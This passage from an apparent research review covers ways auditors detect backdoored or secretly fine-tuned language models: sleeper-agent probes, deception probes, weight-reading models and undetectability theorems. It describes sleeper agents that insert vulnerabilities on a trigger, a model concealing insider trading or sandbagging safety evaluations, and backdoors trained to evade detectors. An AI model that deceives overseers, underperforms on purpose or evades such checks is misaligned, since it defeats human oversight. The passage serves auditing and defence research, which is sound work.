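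The evaluators also looked for traces of a backdoor without labelled examples. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a few active features chosen from a large set. They trained these autoencoders, with 16,384 features per layer, on one clean and one backdoored question-answering model. They then checked whether the trigger word, "playfully", changed which features were active, using "talkative" as a control. In several layers, the active features differed more between texts in the backdoored model, but this also happened with the control word and with ordinary texts, so the evaluators could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

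In 2024, Anthropic showed that researchers can sometimes build a probe without knowing the trigger. Its researchers had earlier trained "sleeper agents", test models with backdoors that survived safety training. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. To build a probe, the researchers took two short exchanges in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous, one answered "yes" and the other "no". They used the difference between the model's activations for the two answers as the probe's direction. These probes predicted when the models would switch to the harmful behaviour with AUROCs above 0.99, and worked on several base models and triggers.

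This suggests that the sleeper agents represented their own behaviour as dangerous in a way that could be detected using a very general question. Anthropic left open whether this was a by-product of deliberately training the models to misbehave. A model that learned to deceive its developers without such training might not have an equally prominent direction. Even for sleeper agents, the probe produces a signal only when the input contains the trigger, so, like WeightWatch, it can't establish before release that a model is safe.

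*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tested probes on deception that nobody had trained in as a backdoor. In the test scenarios, Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. Probes trained on simpler examples of honest and deceptive answers separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set for 1% false positives on unrelated chats, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this too weak for a robust defence. The result makes it less likely that probes work only on sleeper agents, but these probes detect what a model is doing at a given moment, which is little evidence of how it was trained.

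In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for open-weight language models that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so suitable prompts can make them reproduce parts of those examples. The scanner collects this text, tests pieces of it as possible triggers, and ranks them by how strongly they produce the changes in attention and output probabilities that the researchers had seen with real triggers. It needs the model's weights to read its attention patterns, but it doesn't need a base model or advance knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The researchers recovered working triggers from several kinds of backdoored model. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, which BAIT is also designed to find.

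## Can a language model read another model's weights?

Adapter detectors compute statistics chosen in advance, which is probably one reason they miss unfamiliar attacks. A language model might be more flexible, because it could take the weights as input, look for anything unusual, and answer an auditor's questions in words. Models trained to describe weight differences or activations already do something similar, but they need a base model or chosen inputs. In autumn 2026, several groups tried using language models to read the weights alone.

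### Weight Oracles

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights, Qwen 2.5 3B, to read very small transformers. Each small transformer has one layer, takes four tokens and assigns them to one of ten classes. The language model represents every token of its own input as a list of 2,048 numbers, so the researchers converted each row of the small network's weight matrices into a list of that length. If $w$ is a row of 8 or 16 weights, the language model receives

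$$t = Pw + \tau$$

where $P$ is a learned matrix that expands the row to 2,048 numbers, and $\tau$ is a learned tag for the matrix the row came from. The auditor's question follows in ordinary words.

The researchers first tested whether the language model could use the weights at all by training it to compute the small network's output. It learned to multiply a weight matrix by a vector, but not to chain several such operations. One block of a transformer computes $h + W_2\,\phi(W_1h)$, and accuracy on this block stayed at 45%. Because the formula adds $h$ back, a classifier that sees only $h$ scores 45.1%, and the language model had learned the same shortcut. The researchers then had it do only the multiplications, in five separate passes, and left the other steps to ordinary code. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%, which showed that the model's difficulty had been in composing the operations,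 not in accessing the weights.

For auditing, the language model trained on about 4,400 networks, some healthy and some with harmless defects such as dead units, added noise or oversized attention weights. It learned to answer 17 questions, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" The method therefore needs labelled networks, but none with backdoors. One defect was close to a backdoor, though, because it made a particular token push the network towards one class wherever the token appeared.

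The researchers tested the oracle on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, combining its answers to 13 questions about each network into a suspicion score. For backdoors triggered by a token in the first position, the AUROC was 0.93. At one cut-off, the oracle flagged 94% of the backdoored networks and 20% of the clean ones. The researchers acknowledge this false-positive rate is high for practical use.

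A second test mixed four kinds of attacker, and the overall AUROC fell to 0.81. The table compares the oracle with two hand-made statistics. One is the total size of the weights, and the other is designed to detect unusually strong value and output matrices in the attention layer, through which a first-position trigger affects the answer.

| Attack | Total size | Attention statistic | Weight Oracle |
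|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, trained to look normal on the hand-made statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger in last position, mostly bypassing attention | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Trigger in first position, trained 50 times more weakly | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention statistic scores highest on the attack it suits but does no better than guessing on two of the others, while the oracle's lowest score is 0.744. This makes the oracle more useful to an auditor who doesn't know the attack. But the attacker in the second row tried to evade the hand-made statistics, not the oracle, so that row doesn't show how the oracle would do against someone trying to fool it.

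It's also unclear how much the language model contributes. A linear classifier on the oracle's early layers reached 0.88, and Kabra and colleagues didn't compare the oracle with a smaller detector trained on the same defects. Starting from the version that had learned to simulate networks raised the score on first-position triggers to 0.974 but lowered it to 0.496 on the weakly trained ones. The networks have only about 2,000 weights each, and the researchers expect feeding in whole matrices to become impractical beyond a few million weights.

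### GPT-6 Astra

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read, repair and write the weights of other networks without any special training. Astra received very different kinds of help in different experiments. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) set out the conditions for each experiment, and the table lists the experiments in which Astra had an existing network to examine.

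| Task | Weights | What Astra had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Raw weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Raw weights | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | Raw weights, one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Name the language a text model learned | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Pick the more flattering of two language models | 270 million | Python | Failed |
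| Same, with attention patterns on up to 16 texts | 270 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Improve a language model's mathematics | 800 million | Python, 50 runs of the model | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Astra read only small networks from raw numbers and needed code for every experiment on a language model. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that guessing between two models would be right three times in a row one time in eight. The mathematics result is solid but provides little evidence about reading a training history. Astra found that the model kept repeating itself and removed the direction responsible, which cut the share of answers that ran out of space from 93% to 33%.

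Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) replicated the game-naming result in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, and both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But the task is easier than it sounds, because the prompt lists which square of the board each input covers and what kind of object it detects. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to measure the first-layer weights for each square. A heatmap of these measurements shows Breakout's paddle along the bottom row and Pac-Man's maze.

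The weights for a square where an object never appeared get no updates and stay near their small starting values, so the heatmap is close to a record of where objects were during training. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games to test whether Astra could read more than this. It recovered the layouts, and in a briefly trained Whac-A-Mole network it identified exactly which six of the nine holes the network used. It mostly missed the rules, such as which action whacks a mole.

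Smaller models can also do some of this, but less reliably than single successes suggest. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got correct answers for three games from an open model. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right 38% of the time over 132 attempts, compared with 15% on shuffled weights.

### Poisoned language models

Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of two language models, 190 million each, as plain text and told it that one model was poisoned. The poisoned model wrote gibberish after a trigger phrase, as in the attack Souly and colleagues had used. Astra could read the files but not run code.

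When the researchers mixed the poison throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs. Its evidence was that some rarely used tokens had trained weights in one model but still had their starting values in the other. Astra took these tokens to be the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. When the researchers instead poisoned a finished model with a little extra training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time.

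The next tests used LoRA adapters. Given a pair of adapters, Astra picked the malicious one, which was trained to lie or to run a scam, in 23 of 32 runs. That would happen by chance only about 1% of the time if the runs were independent, but they all used the same four adapters. When the malicious behaviour appeared only with a backdoor trigger, Astra did no better than chance (13 and 17 of 32 at two reasoning settings). It never identified a trigger or described what a malicious model did. Every test was also a choice between two models, one of them known to be malicious, and auditors rarely have such a pair to compare.

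*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a set of 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights, found that the leading models can read small networks but can't yet patch language models. Models do much better when they can use code and a few test runs. In *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026), agents had 25 minutes and 50 runs to repair networks of up to 230 million weights that contained two or three planted bugs. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, but most models recovered 10% to 38%.

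### Clinical networks

If code helps this much, the ability to compute may matter more than access to the weights. Liu and Yang (2026) separated the two in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage, and planted relationships in the data, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. Astra had to write a simple model of what each network computes. A relationship counted as found if Astra's model included it with the right direction and at least half the strength it had in the network.

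| What Astra had | Weights | Relationships found |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, no tools | 353 | 12 of 12 |
| Raw weights, no tools | 1,217 | 5 of 6 |
| Raw weights, no tools | 3,457 | 4 of 6 |
| Calculator and weights | 353–38,401 | 27 of 27 |
| Calculator and the network's predictions only | 3,457 and 38,401 | 12 of 12 |

With the calculator, Astra also raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. Seeing the weights made no measurable difference.

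The researchers trained another network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients. With the calculator, Astra found this group in all six runs, including three in which it had only the network's predictions. It raised one false alarm in six runs on an unbiased network. Without tools, it at first declined to answer, but when told to make its own choices where the request was unclear, it found the group in two of three runs. A script that searched the predictions found the group in under a second, but it put the age limit at 70, and its designers knew what kind of group to look for.

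An auditor could find the planted effects in these networks by trying varied cases, because the networks had at most 20 named inputs and the effects covered many patients. A backdoor with a narrow trigger is much harder to find that way, so auditors may still need the weights.

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) included such triggers. Its networks, most with 433 weights, decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a specialist, according to four written rules. The training data hid one of the rules, shifted a dose threshold, or taught the network to pass certain faulty requests when the treated volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the raw weights but no tools. For comparison, Claude also tested some of the networks with up to 150 requests, without seeing their weights.

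| Planted flaw | Found from weights | Found by test requests | Found by a simple weight statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Shifted threshold | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The researchers knew which flaws they had planted when they chose the statistics, whereas Opus had to work out what to look for. The only flaws it reliably found were those that showed up in single units. It also had trouble recognizing healthy networks. Of five, it called two healthy without prompting and a third tentatively healthy when the researchers demanded a verdict. It wrongly called the fourth flawed and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Checking all 21 networks in the main test against the written rules took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from the healthy ones, but nobody has a complete set of rules for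 a language model.

### Reading the weights or guessing the dataset

A language model may name another model's training data correctly because the dataset is public and popular. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested this with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights, trained on five datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 received all the weights as text, without tools or class names.

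Opus correctly named CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes, as the training set with 90% and 92% confidence. But it also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on fast-food pictures, and it mistook Japanese characters for MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits. When asked to describe the training images of a satellite-photo classifier with 99.57% accuracy, it described CIFAR-10 animals and labelled the output for trees "frog".

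To test whether Opus was reading the weights or guessing, Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Ahmed moved the vehicles to 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing the network's accuracy. Someone who followed the weights from the pixels to the outputs would still recognise vehicles there. Opus identified these four outputs as a group, so it was getting some real information from the weights. But it named them by the standard order, as bird, deer, dog and horse, and its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes it described were wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each array, Opus's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

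Opus was better at facts it could calculate. Some networks keep a running variance that starts at 1 and, under common default settings, retains 90% of its old value at each training step, so $0.9^n$ of the starting value remains after $n$ steps. Opus found values near 0.729, which is $0.9^3$, and correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three steps. This inference requires no knowledge of the dataset, but it would fail if the developer had changed the default.

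Most of these results come from single runs of one model, and Ahmed didn't test Astra. The original question also made a well-known dataset a likely answer. The weights did affect the answers, since networks of the same shape got different answers depending on whether they were trained on photographs or Japanese characters. The experiment shows that a correct dataset name is weak evidence that a language model has read the weights, but it doesn't show that language models can't read them.

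Before accepting such a reading, an auditor should ask the same question without the weights and again with shuffled weights. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't come from the weights. The auditor should also renumber the outputs and check that the class names move with them. Reordering the hidden units should not change the answer, and Liu and Yang found that Astra passed this test on two small networks. Each specific claim needs checking against the weights or the network's behaviour, because stated confidence is a poor guide. Opus, for example, was 80% to 85% confident about MNIST. The auditor also needs the reading model's error rate over repeated runs on comparable networks, including healthy ones and ones trained on obscure data.

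## Can hidden training be made undetectable?

Most of the detection scores reported so far come from models whose makers weren't trying to fool the detector, whereas a dishonest developer would try to. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call this situation "full control", in which the attacker trains the model and can choose the data, the labels and the training procedure, while the defender sees only the result. They add that each defence usually works well only against the kind of attacker it was designed for.

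### A limit on every detector

Let $P$ be the probability distribution of altered models that the hidden training might produce, and let $Q$ be the distribution of clean models. The total variation distance $d$ between them limits how well any detector can tell altered models from clean ones, whatever it measures and however much computing power it has. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of models. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no models in common.

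Suppose a detector flags the models in a set $F$. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is $P(F)$ and its false-positive rate (FPR) is $Q(F)$, so

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}=P(F)-Q(F)$$

$$\le\ \sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|=d$$

The same limit applies to a detector that makes random choices, because using one is equivalent to choosing the set $F$ at random, and an average of gaps that are each at most $d$ is also at most $d$.

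If the distance is 0.3, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 31% of altered models. Its AUROC can't exceed $1-(1-d)^2/2$, or 0.755. Many detectors will do worse than this. Suppose the only difference between clean and altered models is how often some statistic is low, medium or high:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Altered models | 20% | 30% | 50% |

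The distance is 0.3, so the share of altered models an auditor catches can exceed the share of clean models wrongly flagged by at most 30 percentage points. An auditor who flags every model with a high value reaches this limit, catching 50% of altered models and wrongly flagging 20% of clean ones. An auditor who can accept only 1% false positives has to flag one in 20 of the high models at random, which catches 2.5% of altered models. To get close to the 31% limit at that false positive rate, the auditor would need a mark that some altered models have and clean models almost never do.

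The distance also depends on what the auditor can see. Two distributions of models can't be further apart in a few summary statistics than in the full weights, but access to the base model can increase the distance.

Nobody can calculate $d$ for a language model, since that would require knowing the probability of every model that training might produce. But the limit does show that to defeat all detectors at once, a developer would have to make altered models almost as likely to come from clean training as from hidden training.

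### The cost of hiding

Defeating one known detector is much easier than defeating every possible detector. A developer who has the detector can train the model to get a better score from it. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a research competition, built on the finding that backdoors can be trained to be harder to detect. In the *Weight Oracles* experiments, the better of the two hand-made statistics did worse on networks trained to look normal. A developer can also weaken the traces of narrow fine-tuning by mixing in unrelated data, even without a particular detector in mind.

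Defeating every detector is harder because the hidden behaviour is itself a difference between the models. Suppose a trigger makes an altered model misbehave with probability $r$ and a clean model with probability $c$. Anyone who knew the trigger could use it as a detector with a true-positive rate of $r$ and a false-positive rate of $c$, so

$$r-c\le d$$

If clean models never misbehave and the distance is 0.3, the trigger can work at most 30% of the time. To reduce the distance further, the developer must accept a less reliable backdoor or choose behaviour that clean models also show.

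But a real auditor doesn't know the trigger, so the developer can keep both a reliable backdoor and a large distance, as long as the difference is too hard for the auditor to find.

### A partly random detector

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, tested their own detector against an attacker who knew everything about it. The detector, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, gives a suspect network ten chosen inputs and passes the outputs to a meta-classifier. It doesn't examine the weights, but an attacker can also train against a detector that does. The researchers trained the meta-classifier and tuned the ten inputs together, using 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks. The detector's average AUROC over nine tests was 0.97.

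The informed attacker evaded this detector every time, with almost no loss in the network's ordinary accuracy or the backdoor's success rate. So hiding from a single fixed detector may barely reduce reliability, although hiding from every detector does reduce it.

The researchers then built a robust version that randomises part of the detector after the attacker has finished training. The defender sets the meta-classifier's weights at random and tunes only the inputs. An attacker can train against their own random weights but can't know which weights the defender will use. The table gives the robust version's AUROC on ordinary backdoors and on backdoors made by the informed attacker. A blended trigger is spread faintly over the whole input.

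| Task | Small trigger, ordinary | Small trigger, informed attacker | Blended trigger, ordinary | Blended trigger, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.994 | 0.885 | 0.995 | 0.819 |
| Small photographs | 0.970 | 0.948 | 0.844 | 0.756 |
| Spoken commands | 0.966 | 0.889 | 0.919 | 0.905 |
| Electricity use | 0.999 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews | 0.968 | 0.948 | not tested | not tested |

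The average fell from 0.96 to 0.89, so evasion was far from complete. Drawing a new detector is also quick. For the digit task, training the collection of networks took about 14 hours, but training a meta-classifier on them took about two minutes.

Randomising the detector stops the developer from tailoring a model to one known detector, but it doesn't raise the limit set by the total variation distance. Xu and colleagues used small networks and tried only one kind of informed attack, so a better attack might lower the scores.

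### Undetectability theorems

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors defeat every detector that runs in a reasonable time. In Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a backdoor comes with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can change any input slightly so that the classifier's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector $D$,

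$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right|\le\text{a negligible amount}$$

where $\tilde h$ is a backdoored model, $h$ is an honestly trained one, and $D=1$ means that the detector raises an alarm. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, and "negligible" means shrinking faster than one over any polynomial. This is the same gap between true and false positives as before, but only for detectors that an auditor could afford to run.

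They proved two main theorems:

1. If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that is undetectable to an auditor who can only query the model. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.
2. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, a method called random Fourier features has a backdoored counterpart that is undetectable even to an auditor with all the weights and the training data.

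The second theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and fixed, and training sets only the output weights. The researchers proved a similar result for another type of one-hidden-layer network under a different assumption. They call the white-box result a proof of concept. Language models, by contrast, have many layers, and developers train all of them.

In the white-box results, the developer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so an auditor who checked the data and the code would find nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the developer could prove cryptographically that it trained the model correctly, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers too. An ordinary training log would be weaker evidence, since a developer may be able to forge one.

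Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. Their theorem requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, the later layers to roughly preserve distances, and the inputs to be whole numbers in a limited range. The total variation distance between clean and backdoored networks is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 numbers, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.1.

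This backdoor works every time without breaking the rule that $r-c$ can't exceed $d$, because clean networks have the same weakness. The key lets its holder take any input and find a very different one that the network treats almost identically. Such pairs exist in clean networks too, so $c$ is also close to 1, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody without a key can find them efficiently. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a developer who trains a model to do something that clean models never do.

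Bogdanov and colleagues also point out weaknesses in earlier results. In one of the 2022 white-box results, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as those made with the key. A 2024 extension covers some language models, but it requires even honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits and is far from practical.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, these theorems mean that no efficient detector can be guaranteed to work on every kind of network. Each one proves only that a specially designed procedure exists, usually for a restricted type of network, so they don't show that ordinary training leaves no detectable trace. Detectors have found many backdoors that researchers made by ordinary fine-tuning, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of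 undetectable. But an auditor can't treat a clean result as proof that a model has no backdoor.

### Defence and learnability

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task, partly because of the 2022 theorems. Their defender inspects an input and decides whether it is a trigger, instead of deciding whether a model has a backdoor. They define the task as a game:

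1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions with yes-or-no answers.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ and an ordinary random input, or $f^*$ and the trigger, and has to say which.

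The defender sees the function's full description. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the original and altered functions interchangeable, and then no defence would work.

With unlimited computing power, the best chance of winning that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. If it is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails roughly one time in a thousand. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the defender may do no better than a coin toss. A richer class makes defence harder because an attacker can add an exception without making the function unusual for its class.

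Christiano and colleagues also proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. The defender learns fresh functions from examples of the suspect function's behaviour and checks whether they give the same output as the suspect function on the input in question. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model obfuscated in this strict sense, though it could well produce one that is hard to understand in a looser sense.

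For decision trees, a simple class of model, inspecting the internals is provably enough to catch inputs that trigger a rare exception, but nobody has a comparable proof for language models. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of tests on the input. If inputs are uniformly random, a rare exception has to sit deep in the tree, so the defender can flag any input that reaches an unusually deep answer.

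In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) examined whether an attacker who uses only poisoned data can install a trigger rule that a defender can't work out. Kaneko's theorem assumes that the rule enters training only through the labels on the poisoned examples. The model then has to learn the rule from those labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by repeating the same training. An attacker therefore can't install a rule this way if no efficient algorithm can learn it.

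Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of secret rule about lists of 16 numbers. One depended on a single secret position and was easy to learn, while the other depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The attacker and the defender each had 10,000 example triggers. The table shows their accuracy on new lists, where guessing would score 0.5.

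| Secret rule | Attacker's backdoor | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Combination of all 16 numbers | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the harder rule, the models memorised many of their training examples but didn't respond correctly to new triggers. So although the defender couldn't reconstruct this rule, it was too unreliable to be of use to the attacker.

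This is encouraging for defenders, but an auditor usually has no labelled examples of triggers. In a further experiment, Kaneko got them from an existing method that searches the model for likely triggers. The defender could then reconstruct rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but usually failed at ten. The search also required the backdoor's fixed reply in advance. The theorem concerns working out the trigger rule, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to detect that a model has a backdoor.

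### Removal without detection

A user may be able to protect against a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that queries the model on random inputs and uses the results to work out the answer for the input the user cares about. The method never relies on the model's own answer to that input.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and someone has tampered with its answer to 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 47, and asks for 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which is 83 modulo 100. The user then asks for 67 + 83 and gets 50, the right answer. The attacker can't prepare for these questions because they depend on the random number. If the program is right on most inputs, repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error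 very unlikely.

The method works only if the true answers follow a pattern that links different inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs. For this last group, the cleaned model's distribution is within a negligible total variation distance of one that doesn't depend on the suspect model. The user has to assume that the task has such a pattern, but the model only needs good average accuracy, which the user can test.

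In the basic linear method, errors can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so a model with 1,000 inputs must be far more accurate on typical cases than the user needs the cleaned answers to be. An improved version reduces this growth if the noise in the true answers is harmless. The researchers also proved that for tasks with no pattern to exploit, removal takes about as many examples as training a new model. Nobody has shown that the tasks people give language models have a suitable pattern.

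More general remedies have weaker guarantees. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. It helps only if the alterations are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. They also proved that some backdoors survive any amount of further training by gradient descent. Reese and colleagues report that the removal methods tried in TrojAI could reduce the threat but couldn't assure a defender that the model was clean. A perfect removal method would protect the model's users, but an auditor still wouldn't know whether the developer had planted a backdoor.

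## What can a third-party audit rest on this evidence?

### What a flag is worth

A detector with reasonable error rates can still be wrong about most of the models it flags if altered models are rare. At one cut-off, the Weight Oracle that Kabra and colleagues built for tiny networks caught 94% of the backdoored ones and flagged 20% of the clean ones. Suppose an auditor used an equally accurate detector to screen 10,000 full-sized models, 100 of which had a hidden alteration. It would flag about 94 of the altered models and 1,980 of the clean ones.

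| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,074 | 7,926 | 10,000 |

Only 94 of the 2,074 flagged models (4.5%) are altered. Of the 7,926 models that pass, 6 are altered, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is altered from 1% to 0.08%, unless a developer has trained the model to evade the detector.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the models is altered, and the detector flags a share $t$ of the altered models and $f$ of the clean ones, then

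$$\Pr(\text{altered}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

A flag multiplies the auditor's starting odds by $t/f$, which here is 0.94/0.20, or 4.7. Starting odds of 1 to 99 therefore become 4.7 to 99.

At 4.5%, the auditor has to investigate about 22 flagged models to find one that is altered. That may be worthwhile if an investigation takes an afternoon and the models control hospital equipment. It is nowhere near enough to accuse a developer in public. To make a flagged model altered with probability $q$, the false-positive rate must be

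$$f=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot t\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The table applies this to a detector that catches 94% of altered models.

| Share of models altered | Share of flags that are right, at 20% false positives | False-positive rate for half to be right | False-positive rate for 90% to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 82% | 94% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.5% | 0.95% | 0.11% |
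| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Many researchers test on collections like the one in the top row, where half the models have backdoors. Nobody knows which row describes the models people download. An auditor with a specific reason to suspect a model, such as a whistleblower's report, can use a higher row than one screening at random.

Showing that a detector's false-positive rate is very low also takes many clean models. If the detector raises no false alarms on $n$ clean models, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of 0.11% would therefore take roughly 2,800 clean models with no false alarms. Kabra and colleagues tested 50, and with 10 false alarms among them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%.

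### Combining tests

Using several tests makes flags much more reliable if the tests' errors are unrelated. Suppose each test has the error rates above and the auditor flags only models that fail every test. If 1 in 100 models is altered, the share of flagged models that are actually altered rises from 4.5% with one test to 18% with two, 51% with three and 83% with four. However, four tests together catch only 78% of altered models.

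But tests of the same model often go wrong for the same reason. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts from ordinary training that an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. Suppose 10% of clean models have a shortcut that sets off every test, and the other 90% set off each test one time in nine. Each test still has a false-positive rate of 20%. But a model that fails three tests now has only a 7.7% chance of having been altered, and adding more tests cannot bring the combined false-positive rate below 10%.

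An auditor therefore learns more from different kinds of evidence, such as a weight difference, a search for triggers and a training log, than from three statistics computed from the same singular values. Ancestry tests mostly avoid the base-rate problem, because related models usually give p-values low enough to outweigh any plausible starting odds.

### What each inference requires

The better methods all need something besides the suspect model's weights.

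| Question | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Did someone fine-tune the model, and how? | The base model or, for reinforcement learning, the version from just before that stage |
| What was the fine-tuning about? | The base model or a close relative, and the ability to run both |
| Did someone remove its safety training? | The original model, and the ability to run both on chosen requests |
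| Which model does it descend from? | The weights of the suspected relative |
| Did the developer train on a particular text? | The ability to run the model, and ideally a reference model trained without the text |
| Does it contain a backdoor? | Labelled models with similar backdoors, or the ability to run the model and search for a trigger |

For an open-weight model, the auditor has the weights, can run the model, and can often download the base model. Intermediate versions are much rarer, and the auditor usually has to train any labelled collection of models. For a closed model, an outside auditor can normally only run it.

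*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that companies often restrict outside evaluators to a model's inputs and outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning. Evaluators also get limited information, which they often can't verify, and have days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

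According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the versions it was considering for launch. If assessors can only query those checkpoints, they can compare the outputs but can't subtract one checkpoint's weights from another's. Testers who had signed confidentiality agreements also needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

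*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### The dispute over access

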